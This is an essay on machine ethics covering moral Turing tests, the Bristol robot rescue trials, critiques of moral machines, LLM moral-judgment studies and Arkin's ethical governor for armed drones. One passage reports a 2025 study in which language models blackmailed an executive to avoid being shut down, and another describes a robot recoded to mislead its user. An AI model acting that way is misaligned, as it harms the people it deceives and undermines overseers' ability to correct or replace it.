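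Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, rejected the whole approach because it rests on imitation. A program might pass by deceiving the judge, or by reaching acceptable answers through poor reasoning. They preferred verification, which requires engineers to design the system so that people can see how it decides and which norms it uses. This is close to what Bringsjord wanted and has the same limit, since somebody still has to choose the norms.

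The test still has its appeal. *Passing the Moral Turing Test*, a 2020 proposal, relied on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and described a simple simulated world where an agent learns to trade off profit against fair dealing. Antipov (2025) examined modified versions of the test for use in bioethics and found that they still had the old difficulties, including imitation and the machine's lack of understanding.

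### A robot that prevents a fall

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) still knew of only two efforts to give real robots even limited moral principles, one by the Andersons and one by their own group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. Other researchers had mostly worked in theory or in simulation. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave the Bristol robot the job of keeping another robot out of a hole.

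The robots were e-pucks, small wheeled machines. One, called A after Asimov, had the ethical machinery. Another, called H, stood in for a human. H drove forward and steered away from obstacles but could not detect the hole, a virtual square 60 centimetres wide in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres.

A's decisions depended on what the team called a consequence engine, a simulator containing a model of both robots and the arena. Every half second it did the following:

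1. It took the positions and headings of A and H from a tracking system.
2. It simulated about 30 moves that A could make next, looking 10 seconds ahead and assuming that H would keep going in a straight line.
3. It scored how dangerous each result would be for A and for H.
4. It passed the scores to a rule that determined which moves A could choose.

Winfield and his co-authors explained the rule with a simplified case of four moves, where 0 is safe and 10 is fatal.

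| A's move | Danger to A | Danger to the human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | A is safe, the human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | A bumps into the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | A is safe, the human falls in |

If the human is equally safe whatever A does, A may take any move that is safe for itself. Otherwise A must take the move that leaves the human in the least danger. Only the collision reduces the human's danger here, so A moves ahead right. The rule gives human safety absolute priority over A's, so A would wreck itself to reduce a person's danger from 4 to 3. That is reasonable for a cheap robot, but perhaps not for one that a hospital ward depends on.

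The rule is based only on consequences, for a practical reason. According to Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, a simulator can estimate consequences, but it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties or has virtues.

When A was alone, it avoided the hole every time. When H was heading for the hole, A left its course and drove into H's path, which triggered H's own collision avoidance and turned H aside. A then carried on to its goal, and this worked in every run. The team then added a second stand-in human, H2, which was also heading for the hole and was just as close to it as H. Over 33 runs, A rescued at least one of them about 58 per cent of the time and both of them 9 per cent of the time. It rescued neither in the remaining runs, about 14, and Winfield (2014), in *On internal models part 2*, described one of these failures as "really great dithering".

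A's successes in this trial were due to chance. The robots never started in exactly the same places or at the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one of them slightly earlier, and A went to that one. The team could have ended the dithering with a tie-breaking rule, but they deliberately left it out because they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis rather than an engineering one. Clarke had found the same deadlock in Asimov's First Law two decades earlier by reading the stories.

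The single rescues are less impressive than a perfect score suggests. A got the position of everything from the tracking system, so the trial did not test whether a robot can recognise a hole or a human being. A laptop ran the simulations, and the team had programmed the arena into the simulator beforehand. H also behaved much as it did in the simulations, whereas a real pedestrian might stop to answer the phone. The trial did show that a robot can predict an accident and act on the prediction in real time, which nobody could have learned from MedEthEx.

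*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), by Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, added the kind of check that Arnold and Scheutz would later recommend. The researchers wrote an executable model of a consequence engine and used model checking, a method that searches a program's possible states, to verify that the engine chooses actions that keep people from harm whenever possible. Their very simple language for stating priorities ranks individuals and then outcomes. They admitted that this would be inadequate in many homes, where a robot might have to weigh a resident's privacy against the need to report a problem. The system also cannot work out the priorities for itself.

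### The same machinery in reverse

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) asked what else such a robot could do. They used two humanoid Nao robots and a version of the shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under a cup. One robot stood in for a human player and had to walk to one of two marked positions on the floor, which served as buttons. Choosing one button won the game and choosing the other lost it, but only the second robot, the player's assistant, knew which was which.

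The assistant worked out which button the player was approaching and compared five actions: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing at either button. It assumed that the player would follow its pointing. For each action, it scored where the player and the assistant would each end up:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the final distance from the losing button. A robot standing on that button scores about 0.08, and one a metre away scores almost 1. The assistant then chose the action with the highest value, and a single line of code defined that value.

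- With value set to the player's score, the assistant pointed to the winning button when the player was going the wrong way, and otherwise left the player alone.
- With value set to its own score, it went to the winning button itself and ignored the player.
- With value set to minus the player's score, it pointed to the losing button when the player was going the right way. It gained nothing by doing so.

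The prediction code was the same in all three versions. A robot needs information about what people want and what will hurt them, whether it is built to protect them or to cheat them. Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots check their ethical rules against a secure server and shut down if the check failed, but doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker. They concluded that engineering could not prevent misuse and that laws were needed.

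The demonstration was small, and the player was programmed to trust the robot. A person who lost money twice on the robot's advice would probably stop taking it. The demonstration still weakens one argument for moral machines, that a machine with built-in ethics is safe whoever owns it, because anyone who can edit that line of code can decide whose interests the robot serves.

### Too much to compute, and principles that conflict

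Miles Brundage's *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014) is the usual source for the general case against expecting too much of machine ethics. Brundage accepted that it may make ethical behaviour more likely in some situations, but argued that it cannot guarantee such behaviour because of the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world.

The Bristol robot illustrates the computing problem. It could simulate about 30 moves in half a second, so comparing every sequence of two moves would take 900 simulations and 15 seconds. Sequences of three moves would take 27,000 simulations and seven and a half minutes, and H would fall into the hole before the robot finished. Faster computers help only a little, because each extra move multiplies the work by 30. Engineers can have the program skip sequences that look unpromising, but it will then sometimes skip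 an important one.

More computing power would not settle a conflict between principles. Suppose an old man asks his care robot for a fourth glass of wine. Fetching it would respect his autonomy but could harm his health. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) gave this example in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* and thought it showed how hard it is to say what a good robot would do.

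Eight researchers replied to them in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), which gives each contributor's view separately. The Andersons, who were among the eight, answered that their learned principles resolve exactly this kind of conflict. They said that if the man's doctor has asked to be told about heavy drinking, the robot should call her and not fetch the wine. Erica Neely, a philosopher at Ohio Northern University, thought the answer depended on what the robot was for. A robot that someone has accepted as a guardian of his health should probably refuse, one that only makes up for his limited mobility should fetch the wine, and in a hospice the harm to his health may hardly matter. She did not expect every contradiction to go away, but argued that machines would have to act without a finished moral theory, as people do.

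Neely's reply works if we hold machines to a human standard, since doctors offer no guarantee either. But a doctor's bad judgement affects her own patients, while a manufacturer may copy a program's bad judgement into every robot it sells, so a machine as good as an average carer could still do more damage when it is wrong. Brundage also argued that even a technically perfect machine ethics would not be enough to ensure good results for society, and the shell game is one reason why.

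### Would Kant have allowed it?

Ryan Tonkens, a philosopher, raised a stranger difficulty in 2009. He asked machine ethicists to find a moral theory that a machine could follow and that also permitted people to build the machine. He took Kant's ethics as his test case, because it was a leading candidate for programming, and argued roughly as follows:

1. For Kant, a moral agent must be rational and free, so a truly Kantian machine would have to be both.
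2. Nobody may treat a rational and free being merely as a means to someone else's ends.
3. People would build the machine to serve them, and would limit its freedom so that it could not do wrong.
4. Building it would therefore violate the ethics it was supposed to follow.

In *Autonomous Reboot*, White called this a "seemingly impossible challenge" because the machine has to be free, but its makers want it to be perfectly ethical and not just reliable. White still tried to meet the challenge, and denied that an engineer who builds such a machine breaks Kant's moral law.

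Two replies in the paper by Poulsen and colleagues are relevant to Tonkens's argument, although neither contributor was addressing him. Alejandro Rosas, a philosopher at the National University of Colombia, pointed to Kant's idea of a "holy will", which follows the moral law necessarily and spontaneously because nothing tempts it away. If a machine could have such a will, its makers would not need to restrain it, and the third step's objection to restraint would fail. The step's other objection, that a free being made for service is being used, would still hold.

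Tonkens's objection doesn't apply to the Andersons' machines, such as EthEl, which reminds patients to take their pills. These machines lack the qualities that make people responsible for what they do, and the Andersons think this is an advantage. A program can work out what a Kantian duty requires without being a Kantian agent, and nobody wrongs it by switching it off. The objection is strong against anyone who wants to build a full ethical agent and put it to work.

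### Does anyone need a moral machine?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins examined the reasons people gave for wanting moral machines, found each one weak, and proposed a moratorium on selling robots that were supposed to have ethical reasoning skills. They did not try to prove that such machines were impossible. Their main point was that a machine can work in a morally serious setting without making moral decisions, so the spread of robots through hospitals and care homes does not make moral robots inevitable. The program Corti, for example, analyzes emergency calls to estimate whether the caller is having a heart attack, but a human operator decides what to do. Therapy dogs also work among vulnerable people without being expected to reason about ethics.

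Alan Winfield, who had built one, agreed with them. In his part of the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, he said that the only machines with explicit moral reasoning were a handful of laboratory prototypes, and that a moratorium on selling them was premature because nobody was selling them yet. Fabio Fossa, of the Sant'Anna School in Pisa, objected to the example of Corti. He argued that Corti needs a person to finish its task, so we can learn little from it about machines that do the whole task alone. When engineers automate a job that takes moral judgement, such as driving, Fossa saw three options: forbid the machine, ignore the moral side of the job, or build in some sensitivity to it. He preferred the last.

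Critics argued that ordinary safety engineering could address the fear that robots will hurt people. Guards make lawnmowers safer and sensors make lift doors safer, without either machine having to reason about morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins added that calling a safe robot "moral" encourages people to believe it cares about them. They would restrict where a machine works if it is too complex to predict. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, constantly surprises its makers but harms nobody because it can only play Go.

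Fossa's reply is the best part of the exchange. He imagined a very weak but clear-minded patient who decides to stop eating. Her robot keeps feeding her, gently and without injuring her. It passes every safety check, yet it is doing her a serious wrong. The example shows that safety and morality are different, but it doesn't quite show that the robot needs to reason morally, because a designer could add a rule that the robot stops when a competent patient refuses food. Moor's case for explicit reasoning applies only if the job needs more such rules than anyone can foresee.

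Adam Poulsen, an Australian researcher on care robots, proposed combining the two. His example was an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user take the controls, because independence matters to her, and takes them back if she is about to hit someone. Safety always comes first, and the machine makes moral choices only within limits its designers have set.

Some of the other reasons for building moral machines had few defenders. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argued against the idea that machines should prevent their own misuse. They described a woman fleeing a violent partner after a few drinks, whose car will not start because its breathalyser detects alcohol. Neely called misuse "a pretty bad reason" for building moral machines, since people can misuse almost anything. Winfield doubted that ethics would make the public trust robots. He thought people would be more likely to trust a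 robot that could answer "why did you just do that?" in plain language.

The contributors disagreed most about whether machines could be better than people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argued that "better" presupposes a standard of moral truth that nobody has, and that people who hand over their moral decisions may lose the skill of making them. Rosas replied that human rights are enough of a standard to begin with. He and the Andersons thought machines could be free of the selfishness and group loyalty that people evolved. Winfield took his own experiments as evidence that robots do not resolve dilemmas better than humans, but one robot that dithered is weak support for such a general claim. Poulsen compared the worry about lost skill to Socrates' complaint that writing would ruin memory, and said nobody had shown Socrates to be right, though nobody has refuted him either.

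### What language models changed

Allen wrote in *The Future of Moral Machines* in 2011 that the prospect of machines capable of following moral principles "seems as remote today as the word 'robot' is old". As late as 2019, Winfield said that nobody was selling machines that reasoned explicitly about ethics. Companies now sell large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text, which will discuss moral questions such as the one about the fourth glass of wine. These models learned from what people have written about right and wrong, somewhat as Rzepka and Araki had suggested in 2005, rather than from a list of duties scored from −2 to +2. Their makers then trained them further to give acceptable answers.

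*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) reports what amounts to a comparative Moral Turing Test. GPT-4o answered 50 letters about moral dilemmas from The Ethicist, the *New York Times* advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. American participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The range of dilemmas is an advance on MedEthEx, which handled one dilemma with three duties. But the participants were judging prose, and their ratings measure whether they liked the advice, which they could do even if it was bad. Critics had found this weakness in the Moral Turing Test from the beginning.

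In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) looked for faults that a single answer would not reveal. They put 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When a rule conflicted with a better overall result, the models had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing. In a follow-up with 474 participants, most of the models tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. Such a model might advise someone not to report a colleague and, if the question were reversed, advise against keeping quiet about him. The researchers traced these biases to the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot. MedEthEx was far narrower, but it always gave the same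 answer when it received the same scores.

There is also no agreed way to grade the answers. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, argued that benchmarks for the ethics of AI systems currently fail. They recommended talking about values instead of ethics, because researchers must then state which values they are measuring and whose they are. This brings back the problem that Allen, Varner and Zinser had hoped to avoid.

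A language model could easily supply the tie-breaking rule that the Bristol team left out, but it might not act on its own good advice. *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. The researchers had designed the situation to leave few other options, they knew of no such case in real use, and newer models have since replaced these. But the models often acknowledged in their written reasoning that blackmail was unethical before they went ahead with it. Explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced it but did not eliminate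 it.

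## How would an armed robot decide whether to fire?

Between 2007 and 2009, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed the ethical governor, a separate component between an armed robot's planning software and its weapons. He did not want the robot's good conduct to depend on the same software that chose its attacks.

The US Army Research Office paid for Arkin's work. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported a grant of $300,000 over three years, with one year each for surveying opinion, design, and building and testing a proof of concept. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), the final report to the Army, describes the aim as an artificial "conscience" that would keep a robot within the laws of war and its rules of engagement. *Governing Lethal Behavior* (Briggs, 2010), a set of student slides on Arkin's design,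 quotes an Army call for proposals from 2007. In that call, the Army left the final decision to a human operator but also asked applicants to consider "fully autonomous engagement without human intervention".

### The four parts

The robots Arkin had in mind run on simple behaviours. Each behaviour turns something the robot senses into a response, such as stopping when there is an obstacle ahead. The robot then combines these responses into one action:

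ρ = C(G × B(S))

S is what the robot senses, B is its set of behaviours, G is the strength of each behaviour, C is the rule for combining them, and ρ is the action that results. Arkin wanted to ensure that ρ is never a lethal action that breaks the laws of war or the rules of engagement. The four parts of his design act at different points.

As the last step, the ethical governor allows, changes or blocks the proposed action ρ. Arkin named it after James Watt's steam-engine governor, which reduced the supply of steam when the engine ran too fast.

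Ethical behavioural control acts earlier, on B. Engineers would write each behaviour so that it could produce only permissible responses. Briggs compared this to not shovelling too much coal into the engine. It would be the better safeguard if it worked, because there would be no unlawful attacks to block. But Arkin described his ideas for it as "initial thoughts" and expected it to need more research.

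The ethical adaptor restricts the robot after something has gone wrong. After a mission, it reviews what the robot did and changes the rules to make the same mistake less likely. During a mission, it keeps a running total that Arkin called guilt. Harmful circumstances, such as the number of civilians killed, add to the total according to their assigned weights. If the total passes a fixed maximum, the robot cannot fire again. A scaling factor makes the same deaths add less guilt on missions of high military necessity.

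This mechanism can restrain a robot only after it has done harm, so it might prevent the killing of a second family but not the first. It also depends on the robot registering that the dead were civilians. If the robot mistook them for soldiers, it would add nothing to its total unless somebody corrected it.

The responsibility advisor tells the people who send the robot out what the robot will and will not do, and requires them to accept responsibility before the mission starts.

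### The governor step by step

The governor's procedure runs only while three conditions hold: the robot has authorisation to use lethal force, there is a military necessity, and a person has accepted responsibility. Each time the planner proposes a lethal action, the governor goes through the following steps:

1. **Identification.** The robot's perception system labels the target and attaches a certainty, for example "combatant, 0.85". People set a minimum certainty before the mission. If the minimum is 0.9, the robot holds its fire, though it may move to get a better look.
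2. **Evidence.** The governor turns sensor data, the proposed action, the mission map and outside intelligence into short logical statements, such as "target is within a kill zone" or "target is near a medical facility". A kill zone is an area where the commander has allowed the robot to use its weapons.
3. **Prohibitions.** Each prohibition describes a forbidden kind of attack, and every one of them must be false of the proposed attack. If even one is true, the governor blocks the attack and reports which one it was. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot reclassifies it as a non-combatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner.
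4. **Obligations.** At least one rule requiring the robot to fire must be true. Otherwise it carries on with its mission.
5. **Proportionality.** The governor searches for a weapon and a release position that would destroy the target with an acceptable amount of other damage.
6. **Release.** If the search succeeds, the robot may fire with that weapon from that position. If it fails, the governor blocks the attack.

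The certainties here are illustrative. If the minimum is 0.9, even a robot whose certainties are accurate will be wrong about one in ten of the targets it identifies at exactly that level. Whoever sets the minimum is therefore deciding how many mistakes are tolerable.

The obligation step is unusual because a soldier may generally attack any lawful target, while Arkin's robot also needs an instruction that requires the attack. If the orders mention only tanks and convoys, the robot does not fire on a lone enemy truck, even in open desert. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) argued that permission alone is not enough, and that explicit instructions make it easier to establish who is responsible for the use of force.

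The governor keeps its rules in two databases. Long-term memory holds the laws of war and standing rules that apply on every mission, and changing it takes a special two-key permission. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission. All the rules have the same format. This one protects cultural property:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
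| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Nobody may attack cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
| Activity | Active |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

Another field classifies the rule, for example under discrimination or proportionality, so that the program can apply the rules in order. The descriptions are for the operator to read and do not affect the program. The governor tests the logical form. The prototype used ordinary propositional logic for this, although the design also allows deontic logic.

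### The principle of double intention

The proportionality step uses the political philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention. The older principle of double effect allows an attacker to cause civilian deaths that he foresees, provided that he does not intend them and they are not disproportionate. In 1977 Walzer argued that this was too lenient, because any attacker can easily say that he did not intend a death. Under his principle, the attacker must also try to reduce the harm to civilians and accept some risk to himself in doing so. Soldiers clearing a cellar, for example, might have to shout a warning before throwing in a grenade, even though the warning puts them in danger.

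Arkin's program implements this as a search. It starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and considers every position from which that weapon would do so. It rejects positions that would break a prohibition. For each of the others it estimates "carnage", meaning damage to buildings and casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly forces, and it keeps the position with the least. If that position is still too destructive for the importance of the target, the program tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapons are left, the robot does not attack.

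The prototype used made-up weapon data. These are the figures for attacking a convoy of two to four vehicles:

| Weapon | Chance of destroying the convoy | Radius of harm to combatants | Radius of harm to civilians | Radius of damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12, a 500-pound bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

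A second table determines how much collateral damage is acceptable. Military necessity runs from 1, for the least important targets, to 5:

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage the governor will accept |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

Arkin's team said that these values were also purely hypothetical. Real values would be very hard to choose, because the table replaces the judgement that proportionality requires. Somebody would have to decide how many deaths count as "low" and which targets to rate as a 4. The bottom row, for necessity 5, is also more permissive than the law. It allows high collateral damage with no upper limit, whereas the law forbids excessive harm to civilians however important the target is.

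### The cemetery and the convoy

The team tested the governor in MissionLab, a program for planning and simulating robot missions. A simulated drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs flew a fixed route through two kill zones. It had authority to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks. For the test, the planner tried to attack every enemy target the drone identified, so only the governor could prevent a strike. The area had no known high-priority targets, and the team set military necessity at 2.

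In the first kill zone, the drone found a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, and the planner proposed an attack. The evidence included that the drone had identified the target, and that the target was a group of soldiers inside the kill zone and near a cultural landmark. The target's closeness to the landmark triggered the cultural property prohibition, so the governor blocked the attack at step 3, before assessing proportionality.

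According to Arkin and colleagues, the scenario re-enacts a real event, which the Associated Press reported in September 2006 under a headline about the US military declining to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The governor's answer therefore agrees with what people decided at the time. But most of the work was done by whoever classified the cemetery as a cultural landmark. The rule's description mentions religious buildings and historic monuments, not graveyards. The funeral itself made no difference to the result either. If the same mourners had gathered in an open field inside the kill zone, none of the three prohibitions that the team listed would have protected them. (The other two forbid attacks outside the mission boundaries and attacks on civilian hospitals, and the team said there were more rules that it did not list.)

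In the second kill zone, the drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. Attacking the convoy itself broke no prohibition, and one obligation, "Enemy convoys must be engaged", applied. The governor therefore searched for a way to attack.

Some release positions for the GBU-12 would have damaged the hospital, and the prohibition on attacking hospitals ruled them out. Others would have damaged the apartment building, which no listed prohibition covers, but that much damage was unacceptable for a target of this importance. The program eventually found a position where the bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The governor allowed the attack because the table permits low collateral damage at necessity 2, though not at necessity 1.

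Choosing 2 rather than 1 therefore put the taxi's occupants at risk. The team described this level of necessity inconsistently, calling it "relatively low" when it introduced the tests and "moderate" in its account of the convoy. Most people would take "moderate" on a five-point scale to mean 3, where the table also permits medium damage. Using 3 instead of 2 would make no difference to the people in the taxi, but it might to the people in the apartment building.

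Another problem is that the search tries the most effective weapon first and stops as soon as it finds an acceptable position for it, so it never compares the GBU-12 with a smaller weapon that might have spared the taxi. On the team's figures, a Hellfire endangers civilians within 20 feet, against 2,000 feet for the bomb. One Hellfire has only a 20 per cent chance of destroying the convoy, but the drone had four. If each shot is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 per cent. A commander might still prefer the bomb's 90 per cent. But under Walzer's principle the attacker should at least consider accepting a lower chance of success to save civilians, and the program doesn't make that comparison. The search also leaves out the option of waiting for the taxi to drive away.

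### What the operator has to accept

The responsibility advisor takes the operator through five steps before a mission:

1. The operator logs in with a name, a military ID number and the date of the latest training, and the system checks that this person may run the mission.
2. The operator chooses from missions that a commander has already approved.
3. The operator reads each obligation to fire in plain language, along with related cases from the news, and accepts the obligations one at a time.
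4. The operator does the same for any prohibitions that have changed since the training.
5. The operator types his or her name to accept responsibility, and the advisor passes the rules to the governor.

Arkin and colleagues tested this on two missions, with an experimenter playing an inexperienced user. One was the cemetery mission. The other was based on video footage of an Apache helicopter that fired on three insurgents, killing two and wounding the third. The pilot then received an instruction to kill the wounded man. In both cases the advisor displayed the relevant rules. The tests did not measure whether people who read the rules behave better, and the team said that experiments on the effect on users were still under way. There is some reason to doubt step 3, since people often click through software licences without reading them.

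The operator can also overrule the governor, whose output is a variable called permission to fire. The variable is either true or false, and an override reverses it. If it is true, one person can override it instantly as an emergency stop. If it is false, an override enables the weapons, and Arkin and colleagues wanted this to require separate coded authorisations from two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The operator would first have to read and tick off each rule the attack would break, and the system would automatically report the override to military lawyers and international authorities.

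The two-person requirement also protects against an accident. An override reverses the current setting. Without the requirement, an operator trying to stop an attack could turn the weapons on if the governor had just withdrawn permission to fire.

The researchers had doubts about allowing this kind of override. They adopted Walzer's view that a commander facing imminent catastrophe may have to break the laws of war and bear the guilt, but they said it might be wise to leave the option out, so that the system could "only err on the side of not firing". This seems the better choice, because the override makes the governor's decisions merely advisory whenever two officers agree to ignore them.

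### What the governor takes for granted

The governor's logic is easier to build than the accurate target identification it depends on. Arkin's team said it was making "a major assumption" that robots will be able to tell legitimate targets from others accurately in the confusion of war. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin listed this among the "daunting problems" that remained, especially telling combatants from civilians. If the robot's sensors misidentify a wedding party as enemy soldiers with a certainty of 0.95, the governor will apply its rules correctly and may still approve the attack.

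The problem is smaller on an old-fashioned battlefield. *Robot warriors to get guide to ethics*, carried on the blog metamagician3000 (2009), described the governor as a design for wars in which civilians have left the area and anyone pointing a weapon at American troops is a target. The convoy test hardly fits that description, since it includes families in an apartment building and people in a taxi. Sparrow, in *Robots and respect*, thought it unlikely that using autonomous weapons against insurgents or infantry in cities would be ethical for the foreseeable future. But he did not think the usual criticisms proved that such weapons could never discriminate, or that they could never be ethical in limited roles against particular kinds of target.

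Turning the law into rules is also difficult. Schieman argued that the laws of armed conflict are especially hard for a machine to follow because they are abstract and hierarchical. Even the short rule about cultural property needs somebody to decide how close counts as "within proximity". The law also has exceptions, such as when a hospital loses its protection because soldiers use it to attack the enemy and ignore a warning to stop. The prototype's rule omits this exception and forbids attacking a hospital in any circumstances, which errs on the side of restraint. To apply the exception, a robot would have to recognise that soldiers were firing from the hospital, that somebody had warned them, and that they had had reasonable time to comply.

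The tests provide little evidence about any of this. The team developed a series of scenarios but described only two in detail. Both were simulated, and neither included a sensor error. The same people wrote the rules, the scenarios and the weapon data. The results show that the program applies its rules as its designers intended, but they include no error rate or comparison with human soldiers. Arkin told the Army that he had completed all of the project's goals, and elsewhere called the same work "very preliminary and subject to major revision". Both descriptions are fair, since the goal was to design and test an architecture, not to build a usable weapon.

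### Matthias's objections

The most direct attack on the governor's design came from Andreas Matthias, a philosopher at Lingnan University in Hong Kong who had spent over a decade as a software developer. In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), he argued that the comparison with a steam engine is dangerously misleading.

The people who run a steam engine have no interest in defeating its governor, because they do not want the engine to run out of control. An army, however, wants to win, and a properly impartial moral check would sometimes help the enemy. Matthias thought this clash of interests made effective control impossible in the form that Arkin proposed. A steam governor also works by correcting deviations from a set speed. Matthias denied that moral behaviour works this way, because there is no reference action to return to and because the comparison leaves out conscience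 and dissent. He also accused Arkin of confusing laws, the rules of just war, rules of engagement and moral rules.

Matthias was blunter in a German-language interview, *Andreas Matthias im Gespräch* (Reisener and Lehr, 2012). He used the example of rules of engagement from the Kosovo conflict, which Arkin had quoted in his book. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects from attack. Another makes enemy aircraft legitimate targets while they are flying in the enemy's own territory, and Matthias read this as covering civilian airliners. He concluded that rules of engagement contradict each other and cannot serve as a moral guide.

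The governor can handle this particular contradiction because it checks prohibitions before obligations. A rule protecting civilian aircraft would take precedence, provided that somebody had entered it as a prohibition and the robot recognised the aircraft as civilian. The cemetery test involved the same kind of conflict, since the robot was obliged to attack enemy soldiers but forbidden to attack them in the cemetery.

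Matthias's objection about who writes the rules is harder to answer. Military officials draw up the rules of engagement and programmers translate them into code, both in secret, so no outsider can check whether the robot follows them. He argued that independent third parties should build any moral component and that the public should be able to inspect its code. He thought even the enemy had a legitimate interest in seeing it. Armies are unlikely to agree to that, because an enemy who knew that the robot never fires near a cemetery would put tanks in one. But independent inspectors with security clearance would answer much of his objection without full publication, and Arkin's design does not include them.

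Matthias pointed to people in Nazi Germany who saved lives by refusing orders, and asked what would have happened if the regime had had robots that always obeyed. Arkin's robot would not always obey. He and his colleagues had written that a robot has a responsibility to refuse an unethical order, and 59 per cent of respondents in the Army survey thought an autonomous robot should have the right to do so. But the robot can only refuse orders that break the rules in its memory, whereas a soldier can also refuse an order that every official rule permits. A regime planning a massacre would change the robot's rules first, much as one line of code turned the Bristol group's helpful robot into a swindler.

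In 2004, Matthias argued that operators cannot fairly be held responsible for a machine that learns if they can no longer predict what it will do. Arkin's team replied that the ethical components would store their rules as explicit statements, would not change them during a mission, and would show the operator any changes before the next mission. This also partly answers the later complaint about secret code, because at least one person outside the laboratory would read the rules in plain language. It does not address the conflict of interest, because that person also works for the army.

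### Use since 2009

It is uncertain whether any armed force ever put a governor like Arkin's into a weapon, and outsiders would find it hard to tell because armed forces seldom publish their targeting software. Communications of the ACM wrote that it was not clear when the Defense Department intended to use his system, "if ever".

Interest in writing the law into a robot's software has continued. HCSS (2021), a Dutch security think tank, recommended programming in core rules of engagement along with international humanitarian law, which resembles the contents of Arkin's two memories. It also wanted operators and commanders to be able to trace, understand and predict how a system reaches its decisions, and to take part from the design stage onwards. In September 2025, the robotics site Robohub reported on a prize-winning conference paper about "restraining bolts", a method for making programs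 that learn from rewards comply with social, legal and ethical norms. Arkin had kept most kinds of machine learning out of his ethical components so that people could inspect every rule.

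## Would armed robots obey the laws of war better than soldiers?

Arkin designed his governor to support a larger claim that autonomous weapons could one day obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do. He did not expect them to be perfect, but he wrote that he was convinced they could "perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of performing", and that fewer civilians would die as a result. This comparison needs evidence about both robots and soldiers, and nearly all of his evidence was about soldiers.

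### Why a robot might behave better

Arkin's most persuasive reason is that a robot does not have to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car speeding towards him has a few seconds to decide whether the driver is a suicide bomber or a father taking a sick child to hospital. If he waits and the driver is a bomber, he may die. A robot can wait, because its destruction costs only money. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, soldiers must treat a person as a civilian when they are in doubt, and a machine could follow that rule more strictly than somebody who fears for his life.

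Robots also need not feel fear, anger or a wish for revenge. Arkin added a subtler problem called scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect and ignore what doesn't fit. It may have contributed to the American cruiser USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The airliner was climbing, but some of the cruiser's crew reported that it was descending towards the ship. A program feels no stress, but it can make a similar mistake if it gives too much weight to its initial identification of a target.

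Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, thought people made too much of robots' lack of emotions. A Pentagon official had praised robots because they are not afraid and do not forget their orders. Sharkey (2012) replied in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* that the same is true of a landmine and of his washing machine. A machine without anger lacks one common motive for atrocities, but that does not help it recognise a civilian.

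Arkin also argued that robots could carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that works through walls, and could combine reports from many sources faster than a person can. A robot working alongside soldiers could also watch for crimes and report them, and he thought its presence alone might improve their conduct.

Most of these advantages do not require a robot that decides when to fire. An unarmed camera can record a crime, and a sergeant can read a radar display. The pilot of a remote-controlled drone is also in no danger, so he too can wait before firing. Arkin objected that people who kill from the other side of the world can avoid thinking of their targets as human. The only advantages unique to an autonomous weapon would therefore be speed and freedom from human emotion at the moment of firing.

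### The 2006 survey of soldiers and marines

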